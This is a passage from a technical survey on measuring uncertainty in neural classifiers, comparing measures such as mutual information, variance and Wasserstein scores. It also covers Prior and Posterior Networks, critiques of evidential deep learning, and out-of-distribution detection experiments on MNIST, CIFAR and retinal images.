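
Total and expected entropy both describe predictions about the label. Another measure is the entropy of the distribution of class probabilities itself. For a density f on the numbers from 0 to 1, this is −∫ f(q) log₂ f(q) dq. It is highest for the flat distribution, as the axiom about ignorance requires. However, it depends only on how much of the range has each density, not on where, so cutting the curve into strips and rearranging them leaves the entropy unchanged.

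Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with the density 12(q − 1/2)², which is zero in the middle and peaks at both ends. In the preprint, they pair it with 3 − 12(q − 1/2)² and say that the two have equal entropy. The second function integrates to 2, so it is not a probability density, and halving it gives a density with a different entropy. A correct partner is

12(1/2 − |q − 1/2|)²

which takes the same values but has its peak in the middle.

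| Density | Entropy of the density | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12(q − 1/2)², peaks at 0 and 1 | −0.62 bits | 0.15 | 0.52 bits |
| 12(1/2 − \|q − 1/2\|)², peak at 0.5 | −0.62 bits | 0.025 | 0.08 bits |

The entropy of a density can be negative. Both densities have the same entropy, which is a problem for detection because one represents strong disagreement and the other mostly class overlap. The problem is even clearer with narrow spikes, because the entropy falls towards minus infinity as they get narrower, whether there is one spike or two.

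### Variance and distance

Variance does depend on where the probabilities lie. For two classes, the variance of the label splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The terms correspond to total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For the four members at 0.01 and 0.99, the terms are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.24. With more classes, Sale and colleagues add up the terms for each class, and can give more important classes larger weights. The epistemic term does not change when a distribution moves without changing its spread. It is still not highest for the flat distribution, but Sale and colleagues note that requiring it to be is controversial.

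Measuring uncertainty class by class shows which classes the classifier is unsure about. For one ambiguous MNIST image, the ensemble members agreed about the probability of a 4 but disagreed about the probabilities of a 2 and a 6, so more pictures of 2s and 6s would help. A single overall score would have shown only that the image was difficult. As an OOD detector, the variance measure performed about as well as mutual information, with AUROCs within 0.013 of each other in all four comparisons.

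*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023), a separate paper with the same main title, uses the Wasserstein distance. If you picture each distribution as a pile of sand, this distance is the least work, in mass times distance, needed to turn one pile into another. Epistemic uncertainty is the work needed to gather all the sand at a single point. For two classes, the point that requires the least work is the median, so the score is the average distance from the median. Aleatoric uncertainty is the work needed to move all the sand to certain predictions, which for two classes are 0 and 1. Total uncertainty is the work needed to move it all to the same certain prediction.

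These parts need not add up to the total. For Beta(8, 2), aleatoric uncertainty is 0.20, epistemic uncertainty is 0.10 and total uncertainty is 0.20. The measures therefore avoid the problem with addition that Wimmer and colleagues raised. Sale and colleagues disagree with Wimmer and colleagues about where epistemic uncertainty should be highest. Sale and colleagues argue that when the only predictions still possible are fully certain ones, a learner is most uncertain if all of these are equally likely. With two classes, that means two equal spikes, at 0 and 1.

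The next table compares the epistemic scores for the six distributions.

| Distribution | Mutual information (bits) | Variance | Wasserstein score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.5, variance 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.0100 | 0.080 |
| Flat from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.0133 | 0.100 |
| Flat from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.043 | 0.0133 | 0.100 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.066 | 0.0145 | 0.095 |
| Flat from 0 to 1 | 0.279 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |
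| Equal spikes at 0 and 1 | 1.000 | 0.2500 | 0.500 |

All three measures rank the two-spike distribution first, the flat distribution second and the normal distribution last. Their rankings differ only for the distributions in between, whose scores are close together. The choice of measure matters little for detecting two clear peaks.

### Comparing members with each other

Mutual information compares each member with the average by averaging KL(pₘ‖p̄) over the members. Reverse mutual information swaps the order and averages KL(p̄‖pₘ). Expected pairwise KL divergence, which Alamri and colleagues trace to a 2019 thesis by Andrey Malinin, averages KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ) over all pairs of members and equals the sum of the other two measures.

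| Four members | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information | Pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.92 | 2.33 | 3.25 |
| 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9999, 0.9999 | 1.00 | 5.64 | 6.64 |

With two classes, mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit, so it hardly distinguishes these ensembles. The other two measures have no upper limit, and both give the second ensemble more than twice the score of the first. This might help rank inputs on which the members strongly disagree, but it also makes the score sensitive to how extreme the predictions are. The difference between a predicted probability of 0.01 and one of 0.0001 may depend more on how long the networks trained than on the input.

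The measures without an upper limit can also exaggerate mild disagreement. In a three-class example from Alamri and colleagues, one member predicts (1/2, 1/2, 0) and another predicts (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Both give the first two classes equal probability, and their mutual information is only 0.19 bits. But reverse mutual information and pairwise KL are infinite, because only one member gives the third class zero probability. Alamri and colleagues show that both measures include a term for the gap between the ordinary average of the predictions and their geometric average. That gap can be large, or even infinite, when the members are not very far apart.

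### How the choice of loss determines the measure

Alamri and colleagues argue that the measures follow from the choice of a loss, the penalty for a prediction once the label is known, so there is no need to defend each measure with its own axioms. They consider strictly proper losses, for which only the true probabilities give the lowest expected penalty. Log loss, which is −log p when the correct class was given probability p, leads to total entropy, expected entropy and mutual information. Squared loss leads to the variance measures.

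To derive them, they draw labels from a model's own prediction and calculate the loss of the true class probabilities on those labels. Averaged over models, this loss has three parts:

expected loss = grounding + disagreement + average entropy

Grounding measures how far the averaged prediction is from the truth, and disagreement measures how far each model's prediction is from that average. With log loss, disagreement is the mutual information, and the remaining part is the expected entropy.

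Disagreement and average entropy depend only on the ensemble's predictions, but grounding also depends on the true probabilities. If every member gives the same wrong answer with complete confidence, disagreement and average entropy are both zero while grounding is large. No measure of shape can detect this error, because the distribution has the same shape as when every member is confident and correct.

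The choice of loss also explains why mutual information changes when a distribution moves. For a distribution with a small spread,

mutual information ≈ variance of p / (2p̄(1 − p̄))

in nats. The denominator is 0.5 at p̄ = 0.5 but only 0.02 near p̄ = 0.01, so the same small variance counts about 25 times as much near the edge. Squared loss treats a change from 0.50 to 0.51 like a change from 0.01 to 0.02, whereas log loss treats the second change as larger because it doubles the probability of a rare event. Requiring the score to stay the same when a distribution moves therefore amounts to choosing squared loss or another loss with the same constant curvature. Alamri and colleagues conclude that axioms of this kind are restrictions on the loss, so mutual information need not satisfy them all.

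This account explains why the measures often agree. If every member's prediction is between 0.1 and 0.9, mutual information in nats is between 2 and about 5.6 times the variance. The account does not establish which loss is best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because neither log loss nor squared loss represents the harm from detection errors such as false alarms and missed inputs.

Alamri and colleagues also tested how more data or more capacity affects a model's uncertainty. They used an artificial two-class task with a curved boundary and known true probabilities. A logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, was more uncertain than the true probabilities justified, even with plentiful data. Small neural networks had the same problem, but with 20,000 training examples it disappeared as the networks became wider. High entropy that looks like class overlap can therefore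 come from a model that is too simple. With only 200 examples, wide networks became overconfident, and more data made them both more uncertain and more accurate.

### Direct tests for two peaks

Hartigan's dip test, published in 1985, checks whether a sample could plausibly come from a distribution with a single peak. None of the measures so far counts peaks. The test starts from the sample's cumulative curve, which shows the share of draws below each value. For a distribution with one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the sample's curve and the closest curve of that form. Its maximum is 0.25, which two equal spikes reach. To determine whether a dip is unusually large, the test compares it with the dips of same-sized samples from a flat distribution.

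The bimodality coefficient is simpler:

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The bimodality coefficient is 1 for two equal spikes, 0.56 for a flat distribution and 0.33 for a normal distribution, and people commonly treat values above 0.56 as a sign of two peaks. It separates the two densities with equal entropy, since it is 0.84 for the one with two peaks and 0.35 for the other.

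A skewed distribution can have a high bimodality coefficient even when it has only one peak. The posterior Beta(51, 1), from the classifier that saw 50 cases of class 1 and none of class 0, has a single peak at 1. Its coefficient is 0.561, just above the flat distribution's 0.556, which is the usual cutoff. A detector using that cutoff would flag this confident prediction as having two peaks.

A more serious problem is that stretching or shrinking the whole distribution changes neither test's result. Members at 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 get the same dip and coefficient as members at 0.01, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99, even though the first group's mutual information is only 0.0003 bits because its members practically agree. For a detector, the distance between the peaks matters more than their number, so a test for two peaks would need at least a measure of spread alongside it.

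### Why five or ten members are too few

All these measures assume that the draws represent the distribution well. Wimmer and colleagues warn that ensembles of five to ten members systematically miss low-probability regions. If a tenth of plausible models contradict the rest, five independent draws miss all of them 59% of the time, and ten miss all of them 35% of the time.

A small sample can also show peaks that do not exist. When the true distribution is flat, about 7% of samples of five seem to have two peaks, with draws below 0.3 and above 0.7 but none between. The dip test cannot correct this, because its smallest possible value with five draws is 0.1, and a sample with four draws at one spike and one at the other also gives 0.1. Two equal spikes produce such a split 31% of the time.

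Mutual information is less fragile than a count of peaks, but small ensembles underestimate it on average. A few members lie closer to their own average than to the true average, so the estimate misses some of the disagreement. For two equal spikes, the true value is 1 bit, but the expected estimate is 0.83 bits with five draws and 0.92 with ten. Wimmer and colleagues' results show the same effect. For the Laplace approximation trained on 1% of MNIST, the average score was 0.58 with five draws and 0.77 with ten, while expected entropy stayed at 0.009.

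Underestimating all inputs' scores equally would not harm a detector, because the inputs would stay in the same order, but random errors that differ between inputs do change the order. Wimmer and colleagues found that average scores over a simple test set were fairly stable for ensembles of 2 to 50 members, but an average can be stable even when individual scores are not.

The compute needed to train several networks limits the number of draws. A last-layer Laplace approximation needs only one trained network, so thousands of draws from it take little compute. With two classes, the logit-normal formula gives the shape of the predictive distribution without any draws. The shape from a Laplace approximation may still differ from the one the true posterior would give.

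## Networks trained to output a chosen shape

A small ensemble gives too few draws to show the shape of a distribution, and a large one takes a lot of computation. Some researchers therefore train a single network to output the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet, in one pass for each input. The network has fixed weights, with no posterior over them, and the shapes it outputs depend on its training loss.

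### The Dirichlet distribution

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two classes. With K classes it has one positive parameter per class, α₁ to α_K, and its density at the class probabilities p₁ to p_K is proportional to

p₁^(α₁−1) × … × p_K^(α_K−1)

The sum of the parameters, α₀, is the precision. The mean probability of class c is α_c/α₀, so multiplying every parameter by the same number changes the spread of the distribution but not its mean. The table shows four examples with three classes. With three classes, mutual information cannot exceed 1.58 bits.

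| Parameters | Precision | Shape | Mutual information (bits) | Entropy of the density (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1, 1) | 102 | Peak at one corner | 0.012 | −10.5 |
| (34, 34, 34) | 102 | Narrow peak in the centre | 0.014 | −5.0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | Flat | 0.38 | −1.0 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | Peaks at all three corners | 1.22 | −18.8 |

When a parameter is below 1, the density grows without limit as the probability of that class approaches 0. If all parameters are far below 1, nearly every draw lies close to a corner. The two-peaked Beta(0.1, 0.1) is an example with two classes.

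The distribution with peaks at every corner has the highest mutual information but the lowest entropy of the density. A detector therefore needs a score that suits the shape its network outputs for unfamiliar inputs.

### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, wanted a network to output one of three shapes, depending on the input. A familiar, clear input should give a sharp peak at the corner of its class. A familiar input where classes overlap should give a sharp peak in the centre. An OOD input should give a flat distribution.

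An ordinary classifier produces a logit z_c for each class and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^(z_c) by the sum of these terms over all classes. These probabilities are the means of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α_c = e^(z_c), so the logits already define such a distribution. However, ordinary training doesn't determine its precision, because adding 3 to every logit multiplies the precision by about 20 without changing any predicted probability.

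The Prior Network's loss sets a target for the precision of the Dirichlet that the network outputs. It measures the KL divergence between a target Dirichlet and the network's output. The target is sharp and centred on the labelled class for each training example, and flat for each OOD example. The researchers choose the precision of the sharp target and move a little of its probability to the other classes, because a perfect spike is hard to train on. The OOD examples can be images from another dataset or artificial points around the edge of the training data.

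No training example has the central peak as its target, because each label names only one class. Whether the network learns that shape for overlapping classes depends on the direction of the KL divergence in the loss. Suppose people label a scrawl as 4 half the time and as 9 half the time. With a target precision of 1,000 and 1% of the probability moved to the other class, the two targets are Beta(990, 10) and Beta(10, 990). The 2018 loss uses KL(target‖output), which heavily penalises an output with little density where the target has a lot. The best single Beta must therefore cover both targets, and is roughly Beta(0.24, 0.24), which has peaks at 0 and 1, the shape for contradiction. With KL(output‖target), which Malinin and Gales adopted in 2019, the best fit is Beta(500, 500), which has a narrow peak at 0.5, the shape for overlap.

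In the 2018 experiments, Prior Networks detected OOD images better than an ordinary network or Monte Carlo dropout. The AUROCs in the table are based on the entropy of the density for the Prior Network, entropy for the ordinary network and mutual information for dropout.

| Training data | OOD data | Prior Network | Ordinary network | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Omniglot (characters from many alphabets) | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
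| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.985 | 0.908 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet (photographs of objects) | 0.946 | 0.887 | 0.869 |

The comparison favours the Prior Network because only it was trained on OOD examples. Its error rate on ordinary images was slightly higher, at 8.5% against 8.0% on CIFAR-10.

Malinin and Gales also added strong noise to the images, in training and testing, to make the digits overlap. The ordinary network's AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.584. The Prior Network still reached 0.998 with the entropy of the density, but only 0.223 with mutual information, because noisy digits usually had higher mutual information than Omniglot characters and so were scored as less familiar. The direction of the KL divergence probably explains this. If noisy digits produced parameters below 1, as in the example of the scrawl, they would have high mutual information and a lower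 density entropy than a flat distribution.

### Peaks at every corner for unfamiliar inputs

Reversing the divergence does not fully separate class overlap from unfamiliarity when there are many classes. In *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) trace the problem to the loss, which divides a fixed amount of precision among overlapping classes. The 2019 target has parameter β + 1 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class. If class c has true probability p_c at some input, the ideal output has parameter 1 + βp_c for that class.

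When β = 100, each parameter is about 34 if three classes are equally likely but only 2 if 100 classes are, which is much closer to the flat distribution's 1. With three classes, mutual information is 0.014 bits for overlapping classes and 0.38 for a flat distribution. With 100 classes, the values are 0.33 and 0.60, so a small error in the network's output could make an input from overlapping classes look unfamiliar.

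Nandy and colleagues therefore trained networks to output peaks at every corner for OOD inputs. Setting the OOD target's parameters below 1 in the existing loss would not reliably work, because the loss then leaves individual parameters uncontrolled. They replaced it with a loss that controls the mean and the precision separately. For a training example with label y, the loss is

−log p(y | x) − (λ_in/K) Σ sigmoid(z_c)

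and for an OOD example it is

−(1/K) Σ log p(c | x) − (λ_out/K) Σ sigmoid(z_c)

The first term is lowest when the network gives the right class a high probability or, for an OOD example, gives all classes equal probability. The second term controls the precision. A positive λ_in raises the logits of familiar inputs, and a negative λ_out lowers those of OOD inputs. A logit of 5 gives a parameter of 148, while a logit of −5 gives 0.007. The sigmoid levels off at both ends, so the second term has little effect once the logits are far from zero. A term based on the precision itself would have no upper limit and could outweigh the first term.

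The next table gives AUROCs based on mutual information. The "broad" version uses the new loss with a positive λ_out, which keeps the parameters for OOD inputs at 1 or more.

| Training data | OOD data | Deep ensemble | 2019 Prior Network | New loss, broad | New loss, corner peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.878 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (photographs of objects) | 0.756 | 0.822 | 0.818 | 0.853 |
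| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny ImageNet | 0.696 | 0.838 | 0.922 | 0.945 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.777 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Corner peaks gave the best result every time. However, on the two tasks with the most classes, the broad version achieved most of the same improvement over the 2019 network, so that much came from the new loss rather than the peaks. Much of the advantage over the ensemble came from the OOD training examples. An ordinary network trained to predict equal probabilities on such examples reached 0.982 on the first task and 0.895 on the third.

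The entropy of the density gave an AUROC of only 0.060 on the first task, because sharp peaks have low entropy wherever they are. Reversing the score would have made it a good detector.

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, later applied the method to photographs of the retina. The classifier decides whether a patient needs a referral for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. With only two classes, the target for OOD images is a Beta distribution with peaks at 0 and 1. They trained a separate detector on about 89,000 retinal images from Singapore's screening programme, using 25,000 everyday photographs and 1,200 retinal images from a public Kaggle collection as OOD examples. At the threshold they used, the detector flagged 5% of ordinary Singaporean test images.

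| Test images | Flagged by the detector | Flagged by an ordinary classifier's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (STL-10) | 100% | 0.3% |
| Textures | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| Retinas from Kaggle | 90.9% | 1.2% |
| Retinas from Messidor, a source not used in training | 17.1% | 2.3% |
| Retinas from Mayuri, a source not used in training | 21.4% | 6.1% |

The detector caught nearly all images of the kinds it had trained on as OOD examples, but missed about four in five retinal images from the two new sources. A clinic is more likely to encounter an image from a different camera or population than a photograph of a car. The misses mattered to some extent, because the referral classifier performed worse on the new sources, with an AUROC of 0.910 on Messidor and 0.877 on Mayuri, compared with 0.929 on Singaporean images.

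### Counts based on density

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, had already argued that no set of examples can represent everything outside the training data, and that the Dirichlet parameters a Prior Network outputs can take any value on kinds of input absent from training. When they trained a Prior Network on MNIST with random noise as the OOD examples, it became more confident further from the digits. They also considered parameters below 1 a defect because such values can't be interpreted as counts of observed cases.

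Their alternative, the Posterior Network, uses no OOD examples. An encoder network first compresses each input into a few features z. For each class, a normalising flow (a network that represents a probability density) then learns how the training examples of that class are distributed among the features. The Dirichlet parameter for class c is

α_c = 1 + N_c × density of class c at z

where N_c is the number of training examples in the class. If a class has 5,000 examples and its density at z is 0.02, the network adds 100 to the flat prior's parameter of 1. Where every density is close to zero, all parameters stay near 1 and the output is flat. Each density must integrate to 1, so a higher density in one region means a lower density elsewhere. An ambiguous digit that could be a 0 or a 6 lies where both classes have high density, which gives a narrow peak midway between their two corners.

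A Posterior Network therefore outputs a flat distribution for an unfamiliar input and can never output peaks at every corner. The flat output is guaranteed only when the input's features are unfamiliar. As with a Bayesian last layer, an unfamiliar image gets the same output as a familiar one if the encoder gives both the same features.

### The objection that the loss sets the shape

These methods belong to a family called evidential deep learning, after a 2018 method by Sensoy and colleagues. That method minimises the expected squared error of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet, plus a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes. Several papers argue that, despite the family's name, the precision does not measure how much evidence the network has.

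*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that a network cannot learn a distribution over class probabilities in the same way it learns the probabilities themselves. A network can learn the true class probabilities from labels because the labels are drawn from them. To learn a distribution over probabilities in this way, it would need a sample of different probabilities for the same input, but no such sample exists because each class has a single fixed true probability at that input.

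In the main example, a learner outputs a Beta distribution over a coin's probability of heads, and its loss is the average log loss of probabilities drawn from that distribution. Because log loss is convex, the loss of the average draw is never higher than the average loss of the draws. The best output is therefore a distribution concentrated entirely at the observed share of heads. After three heads in four tosses, this output would represent complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.75.

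Most methods prevent this with a penalty for moving away from the flat distribution, multiplied by a weight λ. If the penalty applies to every example and the share of heads is h, the best output is

Beta(1 + h/λ, 1 + (1 − h)/λ)

The output does not depend on the number of tosses. With λ = 0.01 and equal numbers of heads and tails, it is always Beta(51, 51), the exact Bayesian posterior after 100 tosses. Its standard deviation is therefore always 0.049, while the exact posterior's would be 0.139 after 10 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000.

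Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) extend this result to a wide class of methods in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They prove that the losses of Posterior Networks and of the 2019 Prior Network have the same ideal solution on the training distribution, with parameters 1 + νp_c, where ν is β in the Prior Network and 1/λ in the penalised losses. The ideal precision is therefore K + ν at every input from the training distribution, however many training examples lie nearby. This part of the loss sets no target for inputs outside that distribution.

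Bengs and colleagues also ran simulations with squared error. They measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 for a spike to about 10 for a flat distribution. After 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, uncertainty was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 1.6 with λ = 0.1 and 4.9 with λ = 10. For the larger values of λ, uncertainty fell with more tosses. The results depend almost entirely on λ divided by the number of tosses, which suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once per dataset rather than once per toss. The simulations therefore show how much λ matters, but they do not demonstrate that uncertainty is independent of sample size, which the formula implies.

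Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose that an evidential network trained on one dataset should output a spread similar to that of the predictions from many ordinary networks, each trained on a newly drawn dataset. The spread across the ordinary networks shows how much the limited data matter. They tested this on an artificial two-class task with one feature, using 100 training sets to estimate the correct spread. Without a penalty, the evidential network's distribution was almost a spike. With a penalty, it was wider but still far from the correct spread, especially where there were no data, and changing the penalty's weight did not fix this.

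They describe the penalty as an uncertainty budget. Its weight fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, and the network can only divide that total among them. Some methods instead calculate the loss of the averaged prediction, but this loss cannot distinguish Beta(1, 1) from Beta(51, 51), because the two have the same average. Across 40 runs on the same data, networks trained this way without a penalty gave widely different parameters.

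The precision can also depend on class overlap. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* that the penalty in Sensoy and colleagues' method is large for misclassified examples, so it lowers the precision wherever classes overlap. In some text classification tasks, the precision alone identified the class about as accurately as the network's own predictions. This effect was weak or absent in Prior Networks, which are trained to output low precision for OOD examples rather than for overlapping classes.

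These networks can still be good detectors, because a detector only needs to score unfamiliar inputs higher than familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues think this explains the strong results that many papers report. They suspect that the scores act as estimates of how common an input's features are in the training data. Shen and colleagues similarly interpret the methods as OOD detectors with poor estimates of uncertainty. On this view, a flat output may help identify an unfamiliar input, but its width does not show how much more data the network needs.

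### Replies and recent results

One remedy is to give the network the sample of probabilities it lacks. Shen and colleagues train several networks on resampled versions of the training data (the bootstrap), then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. This improved detection and still takes only one pass per prediction, but it again requires training an ensemble.

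Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, replace the Dirichlet with a weighted mixture of K Dirichlets, one per class. The network outputs the weights, a parameter vector α shared by all K Dirichlets, and a number τ. The k-th Dirichlet has parameters α with τ added to the entry for class k. With two classes, α = (2, 2), τ = 20 and equal weights, the mixture is half Beta(22, 2) and half Beta(2, 22), with peaks at about 0.95 and 0.05.

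Yoon and Kim trained the network on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Its average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set fell steadily as the training set grew, while two earlier evidential methods showed no consistent trend. This answers part of the objection, but it does not show that the amount of uncertainty is right for any given training set size. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method still needs an external penalty to control epistemic uncertainty.

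For detection, they report the area under the precision-recall curve, which also has a maximum of 1. Trained on CIFAR-10 without OOD examples, their method scored 0.912 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, compared with 0.855 for the best earlier evidential method. On CIFAR-100, whose images are more similar to CIFAR-10's, the scores were almost equal at 0.884 and 0.882.

Yoon and Kim's network uses several peaks to represent ambiguity. For a digit that could be a 7 or a 9, it outputs peaks for both classes, which Yoon and Kim regard as the correct description of an ambiguous image. In Nandy and colleagues' network, several peaks mean that the input is unfamiliar. A user therefore cannot interpret the peaks without knowing how the network was trained.

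Evidential training can also be part of a detector that learns from OOD examples. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) look for unknown objects in road scenes. They paste objects from other datasets into the training images and train a two-class evidential network to separate known from unknown pixels. The detector's false positive rate averaged 2.5% across five benchmarks, the lowest of the methods compared.

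Evidential methods did much worse in a broader comparison. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that Posterior Networks and the method of Sensoy and colleagues were among the worst OOD detectors. They consider this further evidence for the critics. Both methods train without OOD examples, so the result is only weak evidence about Prior Networks, whose good scores depend heavily on such examples.

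## Ambiguous digits against pictures of clothing

A useful detector flags unfamiliar inputs but not familiar ones that are ambiguous between classes. Many tests cannot measure this because nearly all their in-distribution images are clear. Researchers tested it directly by creating a large set of ambiguous handwritten digits and comparing them with pictures of clothing.

### The rotated digit

In an earlier experiment, described in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST digits. They then rotated a picture of a 1 in steps to make 12 images. They ran the network 100 times on each image, switching off each input to the last layer with a probability of 0.5. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7.

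For the upright digit, the logits for class 1 were far above those for the other classes. For the images in the middle, the ranges of logits for different classes overlapped, and the probability of a 5 varied between passes across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The averaged logits alone would have hidden this variation and favoured a 5. Gal and Ghahramani argue that the model should refer such an image to a person for labelling. They expected dropout's predictive distributions to have many peaks, because dropout either keeps a column of weights or sets it to zero. They note that a mean and variance show only part of such a distribution.

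The experiment shows that repeated predictions can scatter on an unusual image, but it included no ambiguous digit for comparison, so it does not show that scatter distinguishes unusual images from ambiguous ones. The entropy of the prediction, one of the scores the paper suggests, would also be high for a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7.

### Making ambiguous digits

MNIST contains too few ambiguous digits for such a comparison. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) looked through the 300 highest-entropy images of the 10,000 in the test set and found only 18 that they considered possibly ambiguous.

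Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, therefore generated their own, in four steps:

1. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. Mixing the numbers for two digits gave an image with features of both.
2. An ensemble of ordinary MNIST classifiers assigned probabilities to each new image, and the researchers drew several labels from these probabilities. An image halfway between a 4 and a 9 might receive both labels.
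3. They removed images on which an ensemble had high mutual information, because many generated images were junk that resembled no digit.
4. They balanced the remaining images so that each class covered a wide range of entropies.

The result, Ambiguous-MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST combines it with the same number of ordinary MNIST digits. Networks train on both kinds, so the ambiguous digits are in-distribution.

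The OOD inputs are pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They have the same format as the digits, so the network can process them unchanged, but none of its ten digit classes is correct for them. A good detector should give them higher scores than both clear and ambiguous digits.

### What each score separates

Mukhoti and colleagues compare four scores: the entropy of a single network's prediction (softmax entropy), the total entropy of an ensemble (ensemble entropy), the ensemble's mutual information, and feature density, which measures how common an input's features are in the training data. According to their analysis, the scores should behave as follows.

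| Score | Clear digit | Ambiguous digit | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | Low | High | Anywhere from low to high |
| Ensemble entropy | Low | High | High |
| Ensemble mutual information | Low | Low | High |
| Feature density | High | High | Low |

They illustrated the first three rows with five networks trained on a simple task with one feature and two classes. The training data had mixed labels near −4 and 4 and no points between −2 and 2. Ensemble entropy was high in all three places, but mutual information was high only in the interval without data, where the softmax entropy of individual networks could take any value.

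Every member of an ensemble may give even odds for an ambiguous digit, while the members make confident but conflicting predictions for a shoe. Averaging the predictions can give both images the same entropy, which hides this difference. Each member's own prediction for the shoe has low entropy, so a detector that used only one member would rate the shoe as more familiar than the digit.

Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two inputs have the same ensemble entropy, the one with higher mutual information must have lower average softmax entropy, so at least one member wrongly gives that input the lower entropy. Because the networks disagree, no single network's entropy can be trusted to measure that disagreement. The proof does not show how many members make this mistake.

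Softmax entropy separated Dirty-MNIST digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 for three networks. Valdenegro-Toro's network, tested on clear digits alone, reached 0.97. Half of the Dirty-MNIST test images are ambiguous, so the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the clear and ambiguous halves. A network that scores 0.97 on clear digits and 0.84 overall would score about 0.71 on ambiguous ones.

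Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the scores in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which images a person should label next. Labelling an ambiguous image teaches the model little. They started with 20 labelled digits and let each method choose five more at a time from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits. Accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels with feature density, but never rose much above 50% with softmax entropy. The mutual information of a three-member ensemble also worked well, but ensemble entropy fell further behind as the number of labels grew. Choosing ambiguous images hindered learning in this test, so the result is better evidence against entropy than a plot of its values would be.

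### Measuring density instead of disagreement

To save computation, Mukhoti and colleagues wanted a detector that needed only one network and one forward pass. A single network provides no disagreement to measure, so their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, uses density instead.

After ordinary training, they pass the training images through the network once more and record the features just before the last layer. They fit one Gaussian to the features of each class, using the mean and covariance. The density at the features z of a new input is

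q(z) = Σ q(z | c) q(c)

where q(c) is the share of training images in class c. If the density is below a threshold, the method flags the input as OOD. Otherwise it uses softmax entropy to decide whether the input is ambiguous. Checking density first matters because softmax entropy is unreliable for OOD inputs. The Posterior Network also relies on a density for each class but estimates it with a more flexible model.

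Density fails if the network gives a shoe the same features as a digit, which Mukhoti and colleagues call feature collapse. The Bayesian last layer and the Posterior Network have the same weakness. To prevent it, distances between features should roughly follow distances between inputs:

K_L d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U d(x₁, x₂)

Here f(x) stands for the features of x, d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage the lower limit with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that less information disappears. For the upper limit, they use spectral normalisation, which restricts how much a layer can stretch distances.

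| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16, without residual connections | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18, with residual connections and spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Density separated clothing from digits almost perfectly in the ResNet, but it did worse than entropy in LeNet. The three networks differ in many ways, so the table does not show which change helped most. A test of separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers suggests that residual connections matter more than spectral normalisation. Density in a network with residual connections reached 0.961 without spectral normalisation and 0.979 with it, while density in VGG-16, which has no residual connections, reached 0.893 and 0.896.

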